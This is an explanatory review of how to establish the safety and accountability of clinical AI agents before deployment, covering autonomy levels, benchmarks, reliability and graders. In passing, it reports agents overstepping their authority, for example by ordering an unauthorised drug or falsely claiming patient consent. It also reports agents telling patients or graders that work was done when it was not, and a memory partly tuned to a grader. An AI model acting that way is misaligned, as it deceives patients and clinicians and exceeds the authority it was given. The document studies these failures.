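# Evidence needed to establish the safety and accountability of clinical AI agents before deployment

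## What is a clinical AI agent, and what would count as showing it is safe and accountable?

A clinical AI agent is an AI system that works on a clinical or care-related task over several steps and uses tools to read or change things outside itself. It might gather a patient's laboratory results before a consultation, order a blood test, book a referral or renew a prescription. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Developers connect the model to hospital software so that its output can trigger actions there. If those actions include making changes, a mistake can take effect before anyone reads it, for example as an order sent to the pharmacy.

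Unlike agents, older kinds of medical AI leave any action to people. A prediction model uses data to estimate, for example, the probability that a patient's kidneys will fail within five years, and a clinician decides what to do. Rule-based decision support raises an alert when a value crosses a threshold. A chatbot answers questions, often fluently, but has no lasting goal and no authority to act. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) draws these contrasts for kidney medicine and argues that prediction alone has changed little in the field because care depends on what people do after the prediction.

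Researchers disagree about exactly which systems count as agents. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it has any one of four properties: it runs in steps whose results influence later steps, it calls outside tools as needed, it keeps memory of the task, or it coordinates several modules with different roles. Thongprayoon and colleagues require more, including continuous awareness of patient data and learning from feedback. A program that starts when a renewal request arrives and learns nothing from the result is an agent under the first definition and a doubtful case under the second. Ardic (2026), in a short review of the field, treats human oversight as a safeguard added in deployment, not as part of what makes something an agent. This usefully separates what a system does from who oversees it.

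For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare AI in the United States and found no shared meaning of "agentic". They argue that this vagueness lets developers, deployers and regulators each place responsibility on someone else.

### One prescription renewal, step by step

Suppose a patient is about to run out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and asks for a renewal through the clinic's website. The request goes to an agent, which first has to establish who is asking and which drug, dose and frequency they are requesting.

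It then needs the patient's history, which is stored in the electronic health record (EHR), the software a hospital or practice uses to keep patient data and place orders. Programs read from and write to an EHR through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a common data standard that gives each kind of entry a fixed form. For example, a laboratory result is an "Observation" and a medication order is a "MedicationRequest".

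The language model cannot open the record directly. As Anthropic's guide for programmers, *How tool use works*, explains, the model emits a structured request, known as a tool call, and other software runs the operation and returns the result to the model. In *MedAgentBench* (2025), a test environment for medical agents, a call that reads from the record begins with the word GET and a call that writes to it begins with POST. The software that runs the calls is a natural place for a hospital to set limits, because it can refuse any POST the model sends.

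*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes reading from writing. If *s* is the state of the record and *a* is a tool call, the record afterwards is *s′* = *T*(*s*, *a*). A read leaves the record unchanged, so *s′* = *s*, while a write, such as creating a MedicationRequest, changes it. The agent sees only the answers to its own queries, never the whole of *s*, so a blood result it never requested cannot inform its decision.

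*Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Matulis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2025) describes a display that the Mayo Clinic built for clinicians who renew blood-pressure drugs. Its contents are a fair guide to what a careful reviewer wants to know. The display shows the date of the last visit, looks for a blood-pressure reading from the past 24 months and laboratory results from the past 12, and checks that patients of childbearing age have had no positive pregnancy test in the past year. For a drug cleared by the kidneys, such as lisinopril, the procedure in *Prescription Renewal Request Reviews by Student Pharmacists in a Family Medicine Clinic* also calls for a recent kidney function test and a dose that suits the result.

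The agent then checks for drug interactions. Suppose the medication list shows that another clinic started the patient on spironolactone last month. Both drugs can raise potassium in the blood, sometimes enough to disturb the heart's rhythm, so the sensible next query is for a potassium result taken since then. The request didn't specify this query, so the agent has to work it out from the result of the previous one.

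If the potassium is normal and everything else is in order, the agent renews the prescription by creating a MedicationRequest, and the order goes to the pharmacy. If there is no recent result, the agent should escalate, meaning hand the case to a human clinician, rather than guess. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which covers a real pilot of automated renewals, similarly requires that a case go to a licensed provider if pharmacy data show a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.

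Given the same request, a prediction model could have estimated the patient's risk of high potassium, and a chatbot could have explained why the two drugs interact, but neither would have sent anything to the pharmacy. Because an agent can also act, there is more to test. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that evaluation has to cover the whole sequence of decisions and actions, because errors can spread from one step to the next. For example, an agent that retrieves an outdated medication list at the second step may reason correctly from that list and still place a dangerous order.

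### Levels of autonomy

Two clinics could install this renewal agent and give it very different powers. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do without a clinician's approval. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US non-profit that assesses health technology, set out four levels in a February 2026 report on a workshop about autonomous care. The report used the treatment of high blood pressure as its example.

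| Level | Blood-pressure example |
|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | A device displays blood-pressure trends. The clinician reviews them and decides whether to adjust the medication. |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The AI analyses readings and recommends a change in medication, or escalates readings that are out of range. The clinician must approve. |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | The AI tells patients to change their dose, following an approved algorithm. Clinicians intervene only if a safety threshold is crossed. |
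| 4. Full autonomy | The AI starts and adjusts prescriptions independently, without clinician oversight. |

PHTI placed most commercial products at the first two levels and called the fourth hypothetical. The scale combines who checks an action with what the action is, although the two can vary separately. A renewal agent might send orders without a clinician looking at them, which seems like level 4, but never start a drug or change a dose. An agent's level is therefore little guide to its risk without a list of the actions it may take.

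### What "safe" and "accountable" mean

*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate agents, criticises earlier surveys for organising the field by what agents can do and leaving open what a developer must show before deployment. Answering that question requires a definition of safety that can be tested against evidence.

A clinical AI agent is safe if the rate and severity of the harm it causes are acceptable for a stated use, population and comparator. Rate and severity must be considered together because an agent with a low error rate can still make a few catastrophic errors. The use must be stated because evidence that an agent can safely renew lisinopril is almost no evidence that it can safely start insulin. The population must be stated because an agent that does well with otherwise healthy 50-year-olds may do badly with 85-year-olds who take eleven drugs.

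The comparator is the standard against which people judge the agent, such as a guideline, a physician or the care patients now receive, and the choice can change whether the agent appears safe. Suppose a hypothetical agent causes serious harm in 3 of every 10,000 prescription renewals. It looks dangerous compared with a pharmacist who has time to read every chart and causes serious harm in 1 of every 10,000, but it looks like an improvement on a clinic where requests wait two weeks, patients run out of tablets and 8 in 10,000 come to serious harm. Participants in PHTI's workshop favoured comparing agents with the care patients actually get.

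Measurement alone can't determine how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit. Those responsible need to make that judgement before the test, because otherwise whatever rate they observe is liable to seem tolerable.

Accountability concerns what happens when harm occurs anyway. It requires a responsible party whom the patient and the authorities can identify, an audit trail from which investigators can reconstruct events, and a means of correction and redress. If the agent renews lisinopril for a patient with dangerously high potassium, the clinic, the vendor or the physician whose name is on the prescription must answer for it. The audit trail must show what the agent read, which tool calls it made, who approved what and which software version was running. Correction means cancelling the order and reaching the patient in time, and redress means that the patient can complain and seek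 compensation. The Utah agreement provides for all of these. It makes the company responsible for monitoring and operation, commits it to log every decision point, and leaves patients free to file complaints and go to court.

Some of this can be measured. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other physical agents, includes an accountability score that combines, among other things, how complete the audit trail is, how accurately it attributes actions, and how long a human override takes to work. The score does not cover redress, which depends more on contracts, insurers and courts than on software.

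An agent can be safe or accountable without being both. It may rarely harm anyone but keep no usable record, or it may injure many people despite having an excellent audit trail.

### Capability measurement and governance validation

Capability measurement means testing how well an agent performs tasks, and testers usually report the results as accuracy or task success. Governance validation means testing whether the limits, records, escalation, stop controls and assigned responsibilities around an agent work as claimed.

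The patient on lisinopril now mentions a persistent dry cough, a well-known side effect of the drug. A common remedy is to switch to losartan, which rarely causes it. The agent recognises the problem, chooses losartan at a suitable dose and places the order. It would pass a test of drug choice but fail a test of governance, because the clinic had authorised it only to renew existing prescriptions. There are arguably two governance failures, since the agent attempted an order it had no authority to place and the surrounding software let the order through.

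A similar case appears in *BABA-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated tasks in which agents act on behalf of patients. The patient had agreed to let the agent contact a primary care office about a mobility device. The agent then booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic and told the clinic that the patient had signed a consent for it. The patient's consent covered only the primary care office, though the appointment may have been what the patient needed.

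The two failures in the losartan example call for different tests. In law, an agent acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) bases a test of conduct on that relationship. The test is whether an LLM agent stays within the authority a person gave it in ordinary language when there is no technical barrier and no attacker. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a test of the barrier itself, which checks whether the controls correctly evaluate, constrain and explain an agent's actions, regardless of the model's skill. A hospital has reason to want both tests, because a well-behaved agent can run for months with broken controls and nobody will notice until an update changes the agent's behaviour.

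*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) uses "governance" in a wider sense, to mean the continuing work of monitoring, evaluating and improving a system after it goes live. Governance validation is narrower, and much of it can happen before the system is used with patients.

### Kinds of study

Evidence about clinical AI agents comes mainly from five kinds of study:

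- A benchmark gives the agent a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers or actions against a standard set in advance.
- A simulation puts the agent in an artificial clinic, where patients and records respond to what it does.
- A silent trial runs the agent on live patient data but hides its outputs from care and only records them for comparison.
- A workflow study follows a tool in daily work and measures such things as time saved, edits, acceptance or clinician burden.
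- A randomised trial assigns patients, clinicians or clinics by chance to care with or without the agent and compares the results, ideally patient outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) arranges evaluation on a scale of maturity, from static benchmarks and simulation, through past clinical data and external validation, to prospective assessment in real workflows. Silent trials, one stage of such a scale, suit agents less well than prediction models. The agent's orders never take effect in a silent trial, so each later step it takes starts from a patient record and clinical situation that its earlier actions would have changed.

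*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) sets out a similar order for introducing a system: tests of each component, then silent running, then a prospective study in which clinicians still make the final decisions. Success at one stage is not enough to move to the next, which also requires acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, named clinical and technical owners, a rollback procedure and a written account of unresolved risks.

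## Do high benchmark scores show that a clinical agent is safe?

A high benchmark score does not show that a clinical agent is safe, although a low one can be a good reason to keep the agent away from patients. Evaluations tend to start with benchmarks because they put nobody at risk. Many claims of physician-level performance rest on narrow benchmarks or controlled evaluations, according to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), which introduces a report by researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other centres. Such tests leave out much of the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care. What a score shows depends on the tasks the agent had to perform.

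### What an agent does to pass

*MedAgentBench* contains 300 tasks in ten categories, all written by physicians. The tasks take place in a virtual EHR with 100 patient profiles and 785,207 records, including laboratory results, vital signs, diagnoses and medication orders. For each task, the agent receives a written instruction and a list of nine functions for searching the record or adding to it. It sends a request, reads the reply and decides what to do next, for up to eight rounds.

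*MedAgentBench v2* (Chen, Postelnik and colleagues) reproduces one of these tasks. The agent must check a patient's latest potassium result and, if it is low, order replacement potassium and a repeat blood test for eight the next morning. The task's dosing rule is 10 milliequivalents (the usual unit for potassium) for every 0.1 the result is below 3.5. For a patient at 3.2, a successful agent searches for the result, calculates a dose of 30 milliequivalents, sends a MedicationRequest for the potassium and a ServiceRequest for the blood test, and finishes.

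A program then grades the attempt by comparing the agent's answer with the correct one and, if the task calls for an order, checking the contents of the request. The agent gets one try at each task, and its score is the share of tasks it passes.

None of the orders takes effect. When the agent sends a write request, the test environment checks only the format, replies that the request succeeded and leaves the record unchanged (*s′* = *s* in the notation of *PhysicianBench*). If the agent looked up its own potassium order, it would find nothing. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether an agent would place the same order twice, notice that the pharmacy had rejected one, or respond sensibly if the next morning's potassium came back too high.

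The dosing rule also removes much of the need for clinical judgment. People with failing kidneys cannot easily clear extra potassium, so a careful clinician would check kidney function and the patient's other drugs before ordering potassium. But an agent can pass the test by following the rule, without checking either.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the best of the 12 models in the original tests, passed 69.67% of the tasks. It passed 85% of the tasks that required only information, but just 54% of those that required an action. The 54% figure matters far more for a hospital deciding whether to let an agent place orders.

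Chen and colleagues have since improved on those results by rewriting the agent's instructions and giving it better tools, including a calculator and search functions that prevented badly formed requests. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, their agent passed 91.0% of the same 300 tasks. The model had changed too, but they credit the better tools and instructions with large gains. A *MedAgentBench* score therefore reflects the model together with its instructions and tools, and a hospital that connects the same model to different software can't assume it will get the same result.

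They also report 98% for a version with a memory. After a failed task, this agent wrote itself a short correction based on the instruction, its own wrong answer and the grader's output, and kept it for later tasks. One correction concerned HbA1c, a blood test of long-term sugar control. The instruction was to order a new test if the last result was more than a year old, but it didn't cover patients who had no result at all. The correction was to treat those patients as overdue. That may be sound medicine, but the agent was partly learning how this grader scored answers. The researchers also built the memory from up to five failed tasks in each category and tested the agent on the remaining tasks. Removing failed tasks from the test raises the score even if the agent learns nothing.

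A fairer check came from 300 new tasks, on which the agent scored 88.67%. OpenAI's o3 model drafted them, a physician chose the ten most clinically relevant, and the researchers varied each across 30 patients. Three of the failures differ greatly in what they would mean on a ward:

- Asked to stop drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, the agent cancelled one order for ondansetron, an anti-sickness drug, and missed a second that appeared only as free text.
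- Asked to stop the older of two duplicate orders for heparin, which prevents clotting, it did not work out how to discontinue an order.
- Asked for two average heart rates for patients with no readings, it returned "-1" once where the grader expected it twice.

These failures lower the score equally, although only the first two could hurt anyone. Chen and colleagues write that agents need more than 95% accuracy in practice, but that threshold means little until someone specifies which mistakes may make up the other 5%. They also recommend that an agent only propose medication changes and that physicians decide.

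### When the right step is to stop

If the renewal agent finds no recent potassium result, it should hand the case to a clinician. The agent that scored 91% did not have that option. Its standing instructions stated that the record contained everything it needed, forbade clarifying questions and required an answer every time, so its score does not measure whether it would escalate when it should.

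*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made that decision part of the test. Its 25 scenarios are audits of past care, such as whether staff followed a protocol or whether a clinical event occurred within a given period. Each scenario covers 30 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records with identifying details removed, for a total of 750 cases. The agent searches the patient's chart, consults the relevant guidelines and chooses among four verdicts: "Yes", "No" and two kinds of "Indeterminate", one for cases that lack data and one for cases that remain medically ambiguous. More evidence could settle a case that lacks data, so a clinic would order the missing test. It would ask a specialist about an ambiguous case, which needs an expert's interpretation even after a full review.

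Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1% across 16 agentic systems, each consisting of a model and the software that runs it. Accuracy was 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower when a correct verdict counted only if the agent took no prohibited shortcut to reach it.

A shorter Scale AI article, also called *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026), describes a patient with cirrhosis (severe liver scarring) who arrived at hospital confused. Such confusion nearly always has a trigger, and the systems correctly found that the patient had stopped taking a medicine that clears toxins. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had sampled, and infection of that fluid is the most dangerous trigger. The defensible verdict was "Indeterminate: Lack of Data", yet 13 of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, some with 100% confidence. Seven relied on a chest X-ray and blood and urine cultures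 to rule out infection, although none of these tests examines the abdominal fluid.

Across the benchmark, systems gave a firm answer in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases where the reference verdict called for deferral. The opposite error, deferring when the record settled the question, was much rarer, at 7.3% to 16.5%. Having the models reason at greater length, by moving from low to high effort, changed accuracy by only 0.7 points.

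Three AI systems produced the reference verdicts, which matched independent clinicians on 91% of the cases with a defined label in a checking sample, so some apparent errors may be errors in the reference. The audits also concern admissions that have ended. An agent in live care could ask for the missing fluid sample, but *CliniCARE-Bench* does not test whether it would. Still, all 16 systems tended to answer too often, which is the dangerous kind of error for an agent with write access.

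An agent that deals with patients needs to recognise urgency as well as missing data. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi et al., 2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical agents given the same request. One books an appointment flawlessly without asking how severe the symptoms are. The other asks first, notices a risk from the patient's medications and escalates to an urgent video or phone consultation. Both make correct tool calls, so a test of tool use alone would score them equally.

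The benchmark, built at Amazon, pairs the agent with a language model that plays the patient. The agent has 15 tools for appointments, prescriptions, remote consultations and patient profiles. Unlike in *MedAgentBench*, its actions change the simulated system. A panel of language models scores each conversation on six dimensions, including clinical safety and triage (judging how urgently a patient needs care).

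Vatanparvar and colleagues ran ten models through the same 1,200 scenarios. The models differed most on triage, where pass rates ranged from 32% for the weakest to 88% for the strongest. A common failure was carrying out an administrative request without any clinical screening. The weakest models often failed on clinical safety and workflow accuracy, sometimes telling patients they had done things they had not. The strongest failed on these measures in only 1% to 3% of cases, for example by relying on unverified tool results or leaving out crisis resources in an emergency.

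This is a real improvement, and a clinic choosing between models could use it. But an agent with a 99% pass rate on clinical safety still fails in 12 of 1,200 conversations. Leaving crisis resources out of an emergency conversation could lead to a death, so that pass rate may still be too low for an agent that thousands of patients use.

### Beating physicians in a simulation

Some benchmarks compare AI with physicians directly, and AI now wins some of these contests easily. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system that asks for information about a case, requests tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

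| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The emergency cases make it less likely that MAI-DxO did well only because it is good at diagnosing rare diseases. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* describes an earlier test in which 21 generalists had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues and solved 19.9% of the complex cases. The newer study let physicians use references, which raised their score on the complex cases by 14 points, but MAI-DxO still outperformed them by a wide margin. Both studies compared it with physicians working alone. In a hospital, a generalist with a baffling case would usually call in specialists, and neither study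 measured how a specialist team would do.

The simulation also ends at the diagnosis. The researchers recorded which tests the system requested and estimated their cost, but the simulation did not include harms such as bleeding from a biopsy or a patient getting worse while waiting for a scan. As EconoTimes notes, the study did not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes. MAI-DxO did not have to place an order in a working EHR or stay within a clinic's permissions either, so its 83% score is no evidence about the renewal agent's most dangerous step.

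Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That would test the system on what real patients say about their illnesses. Comparing assessments can't show whether patients do better when clinicians use the system.

### The assumptions between a score and a patient

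A hospital that treats any of these scores as evidence about care has to assume that the test resembles its own situation in the ways that matter. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) sorts such assumptions by the data needed to check them. Task assumptions concern the model's inputs and outputs, such as who writes the questions and whether a conversation has one turn or many. Researchers can check them by comparing the test with real conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, which no benchmark records.

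Applied to the renewal of lisinopril, their distinction looks like this:

| Assumption behind the score | What it means for the renewal agent | Can a better benchmark settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The cases resemble real ones | The test has the clinic's own mix of ages, illnesses and drugs | Yes, with a sample of real requests |
| Users write as the test instructions do | Patients name the right drug and dose in one clear message | Yes, with recorded conversations |
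| The needed data are available | The medication list includes the spironolactone from another clinic | Partly |
| People respond to the output as expected | Clinicians catch bad renewals, and patients take the tablets | No |
| The score tracks patient benefit | More correct renewals mean fewer strokes and less harm from drugs | No |

Raman and colleagues classify the completeness of the data as a task assumption, and a benchmark can test how an agent handles missing data by deleting a laboratory result. But a benchmark built from a hospital's records also has the same gaps as those records. If the spironolactone was never recorded, the answer key omits it too, and the grader will mark a dangerous renewal as correct.

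Chen and colleagues concede that the instructions in both sets of *MedAgentBench* tasks were often more explicit than real ones. A physician is unlikely to spell out every condition of an order and may expect the system to fill in the rest.

To estimate how much such assumptions matter, Raman and colleagues reanalysed a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which people used language models to identify a medical condition and decide what kind of care it needed. If *B* is performance on the benchmark and *D* is performance in use, the gap is roughly a sum of contributions, one for each assumption that fails:

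*D* − *B* = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

On the benchmark, where a single prompt contained complete information, the models identified the condition 95% of the time. This fell to 83% when patients instead of doctors wrote the prompts, and to 64% when full conversations replaced single messages. With real users in charge, it fell to 34%, no better than for people who had no language model. Better benchmarks could have exposed the first two drops, which account for 31 of the 61 points lost. Raman and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 points to outcome assumptions, chiefly that people would act on what the model told them.

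The division is rough because the 30 points are what remained after the other two steps, so they include anything else that differed between the conversations and the trial. The paper also warns that the order of the steps affects the split and that the numbers may not carry over to other settings. They carry over least well to agents that act alone, because in the trial a person stood between the model and the decision, and much of the loss may have occurred there. A renewal agent that sends orders without review has no person in that position, who could misunderstand its output but could also stop a wrong order.

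The last row of the table applies at every autonomy level. In another study that Raman and colleagues discuss, health workers judged patient notes to be better when a language model helped write them, but the model did not help the workers direct tests, such as malaria tests, to the patients who needed them. The workers' approval was a proxy outcome, a convenient measure used in place of the one that matters. Task success on a benchmark is also a proxy, and only data on patients can show how closely it follows their health.

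### Selecting candidates and ruling them out

*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a 2026 paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, proposes that developers use benchmarks to find candidate models and methods, but never to justify deployment. It calls for more prospective studies to support deployment decisions. Part of its argument is that many health AI systems with strong accuracy on past data, such as Epic's sepsis model, have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores have brought clinical benefit.

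A benchmark with a few hundred tasks can miss rare harms. If an agent makes a dangerous error once in every 200 tasks, it has about a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent tasks without one. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some limit *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* consecutive tasks without an error. A limit of 3 in 10,000, the rate of serious harm in the earlier renewal example, would require about 10,000 error-free tasks. *MedAgentBench* has 300 tasks, and because they come from only ten categories, they provide less information than 300 unrelated tasks would.

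Even a very large benchmark can mislead if the model has already seen the questions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), by Desikan, Rajgarhia and colleagues at the AI company Centific, cites a review of 53 medical benchmarks in which 92% did not address this possibility. The review also found that 94% did not test robustness and 96% did not assess how a model handles uncertainty.

Critics of clinical benchmarks sometimes attack a stronger claim than the *MedAgentBench* team makes. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025), the physician Kameron Black says that before anyone uses these agents, "we need to know how often and what type of errors are made". Jonathan Chen, the senior author, wants reproducible tasks that developers can use to improve their agents. A benchmark serves both purposes well. Developers can run the same tasks after every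 change to the model or its tools, compare several products under equal conditions, and test emergencies that would be unethical to stage with patients.

Both camps can therefore accept using benchmarks to choose candidates, but they may not agree on how much a low score should count against an agent. If systems with modest scores have helped patients, as *Position* reports, a strict cut-off would sometimes reject a useful tool. Some failures are also caused by flaws in the test, such as the missing second "-1". Chen and colleagues also found that their agent could see at most 200 search results, while the grader checked its answer against as many as 5,000.

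Failure on a benchmark task is the strongest reason to rule out an agent when the agent would perform that task in use and the test conditions were easier than the clinic's. The language models in the Bean trial chose the right level of care only 56% of the time on the benchmark, where they had complete information and a single clean prompt, and 44% of the time with real users. The benchmark result was sufficient reason, even before the trial, not to rely on them for that decision. Similarly, an agent that misses the free-text ondansetron order in a tidy virtual record is unlikely to find it in a messier real one.

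If an agent scores low on a benchmark, a hospital can rule out that configuration for the job being tested, and the developer can fix the agent and test it again. An agent that scores high can move on to the next study. For either decision, the hospital needs separate results for each kind of action and a separate list of dangerous errors, because an average over 300 tasks can hide a complete failure at the one task the hospital wants to hand over.

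## How reliable are an agent's individual actions, and can automatic graders catch the unsafe ones?

Most benchmarks run each task once, so a high score doesn't show whether an agent would do the same thing for the same patient tomorrow. The score also depends on a grader, and developers increasingly use a second language model as the grader. A dangerous action that the grader misses counts as a success.

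### What a 90% success rate can hide

Suppose the renewal agent has a 90% chance of handling any request correctly, and the result of one run doesn't affect the next. A patient who renews lisinopril every three months makes eight requests in two years. The chance that the agent handles all eight correctly is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so most such patients would experience at least one error.

The result is different if the errors cluster. Suppose the agent always succeeds with 90% of patients and always fails with the other 10%, perhaps because it misreads free text in their medication lists. Its success rate is still 90%, but now 90% of patients get eight correct renewals in a row and the rest get none. In general, if *pᵢ* is the chance of success on task *i*, the share of tasks on which all *k* runs succeed is the average of *pᵢᵏ*. With an average success rate of 90% and eight runs, that share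 can be anywhere from 43% to 90%. A benchmark that runs each task only once can't show where in that range an agent falls.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring consistency separately from accuracy. Its score for consistency of outcomes is the average of (2*pᵢ* − 1)², where *pᵢ* is the agent's success rate on task *i*. An agent that always fails the same tasks and always passes the rest scores 1, while one that fails every task 10% of the time scores 0.64. A hospital can do more about the first kind of error, because testing can identify the affected patients and staff can handle their requests. But an agent that fails every time also scores 1, so a high consistency score doesn't show that an agent is accurate. The paper leaves safety out of its combined reliability score so that an average cannot hide rare catastrophic harm.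 Across 15 models and two benchmarks, it found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, three times on the 100 tasks of *PhysicianBench*, which come from real specialist consultations. It completed 46.3% of the tasks on an average run and 28% on all three. The second figure would have been 46.3% if the model had completed the same tasks every time, and about 10% (0.463³) if every task had been equally hard and the runs independent. Its successes therefore clustered on certain tasks, but about four in ten of the tasks it completed on an average run were ones it failed on at least one other run.

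### When the same request produces different orders

Success rates don't show what changed between runs. To see that, researchers have to compare the orders themselves, as Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues did in *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026). They tested two small open models on 50 *MedAgentBench* tasks that can involve a write action. Each model attempted each task five times with identical inputs at both a low and a high temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, for a total of 1,000 runs.

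The table counts groups of five identical runs. It leaves out tasks on which the agent never placed an order.

| | Qwen3-4B, low | Qwen3-4B, high | Llama-3.1-8B, low | Llama-3.1-8B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with at least one order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed in any way | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order present on some runs, missing on others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different clinical content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
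| Pass/fail verdict changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

In the last column, the differences in clinical content mostly concerned the code for what was ordered or measured (23 groups) or a recorded value (18), but five groups differed in the medication and three in the dose. Missing orders rarely came with any warning. Of the 72 runs that lacked an order another run had placed, 61 ended with the agent declaring the task finished. On some tasks the right decision was to order nothing, so the runs that placed the order may have been the wrong ones, but the five runs can't all have been right.

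The benchmark's verdict often did not reflect these differences. In 22 of the 43 groups, the orders differed across the five runs but the verdict stayed the same. Nearly all of those verdicts were failures, so the score did not distinguish between different ways of failing.

The study's main limit is that it doesn't show whether strong agents are also inconsistent when they succeed. Its models were far weaker than the leading ones and passed only 18% to 31% of runs. When all five runs in a group passed, their orders never differed clinically. The study therefore shows only that weak agents fail inconsistently. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that their rates don't generalise, but argue that small models matter to hospitals that can't send records to an outside company.

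Setting the temperature to zero should remove the randomness, and on an otherwise idle machine it did. When other requests were running at the same time, as they would be in a hospital, identical calls returned more than one answer in four of twelve test settings.

Some orders also went to the wrong address. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same referral to two addresses on the actual record server, which created the referral at one and rejected it at the other. *MedAgentBench* had returned a success message for both, and an agent has no reason to try again after a false confirmation.

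### Scoring how the agent worked

A correct note can also hide a missing order. When Liu and colleagues examined the errors of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, they found that the most common failure to carry out an action was writing the right action in the note but never creating the order. A clinician reading that note would assume the drug had been ordered. A grader that reads only the agent's text would miss this error, but *PhysicianBench* detects it because its grader queries the record afterwards.

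Tang and Wang (2026), in *MedHarnessBench*, go further and score the process separately from the result. They combine 342 tasks from three existing benchmarks: the 100 from *PhysicianBench*, 135 administrative tasks such as insurance approvals, and 107 that involve medical images and reports. Each task keeps its original pass/fail test. Seven further scores, each from 0 to 1, measure whether the agent:

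- completed the required actions
- used its tools properly
- gathered the right evidence about the right patient
- took the steps in a workable order
- left a record from which others could reconstruct the run
- verified its actions, before and after taking them
- stayed within clinical and authorisation limits

On the *PhysicianBench* tasks, GPT-5.5 was much worse at verifying its actions (0.46) than at completing them (0.87). Such an agent might order potassium correctly but never check that the order exists.

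An agent's task success can also improve while its process gets worse, or the reverse. Tang and Wang tested eight models with and without a "harness", software around the model that supplies evidence, tracks progress, prompts checks and enforces limits. On the administrative tasks, the harness raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verification score from 0.34 to 0.57, but its task success fell slightly, from 0.193 to 0.178. For Kimi K2.7 Code, the harness raised task success from 0.244 to 0.274 but lowered the score for staying within limits from 0.72 to 0.63. A hospital that looked only at completed tasks would have counted the change in Kimi K2.7 Code as an improvement.

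Pass@3, the measure of task success, is a poor measure of safety because it estimates the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. This suits programming, where the user can keep the best attempt and discard the rest. If a clinical agent gets a dose right only on the third attempt, the patient may already have received two wrong doses.

To check the process scores, Tang and Wang planted one failure at a time in clean runs without changing the final answer. On average, the score meant to detect each failure fell the most, but this was less dependable in individual runs. When the planted failure was a breach of the agent's limits, the matching score fell the most only 51% of the time. Some scores also rely on language models as evaluators. The scores help identify why an agent fails, but Tang and Wang state that these scores do not establish readiness for clinical use.

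### Finding the evidence and not acting on it

Acting correctly on evidence is harder in long illnesses, because each new result can change what should happen next. In *Seeing Is Not Acting*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built the WARD benchmark from the hospital records of 40 patients, covering 95 admissions. They stopped each record at several decision points, 240 in all, and showed the model only the information available at that point. They then asked it which evidence mattered, what state the patient was in and what to do next.

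The median F1 score across 12 models was 48% for recognising evidence, 18% for describing the patient's state and 12% for choosing the next actions. F1 falls when a model misses correct items or adds wrong ones.

Models might score low on action simply because they missed evidence, so Ding and colleagues also looked at cases where the model had identified the relevant evidence. In 74% to 91% of these cases, depending on the model, it then missed or contradicted a conclusion or critical action that depended on that evidence. In the renewal example, this would mean that the agent noted the high potassium but renewed the lisinopril anyway.

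The scoring was strict, so the absolute scores understate performance. Three physicians who answered 50 of the same decision points averaged only 35% for next actions, compared with 16% for the models. That is a large gap, but the models' score does not mean that 84% of their proposed actions were harmful.

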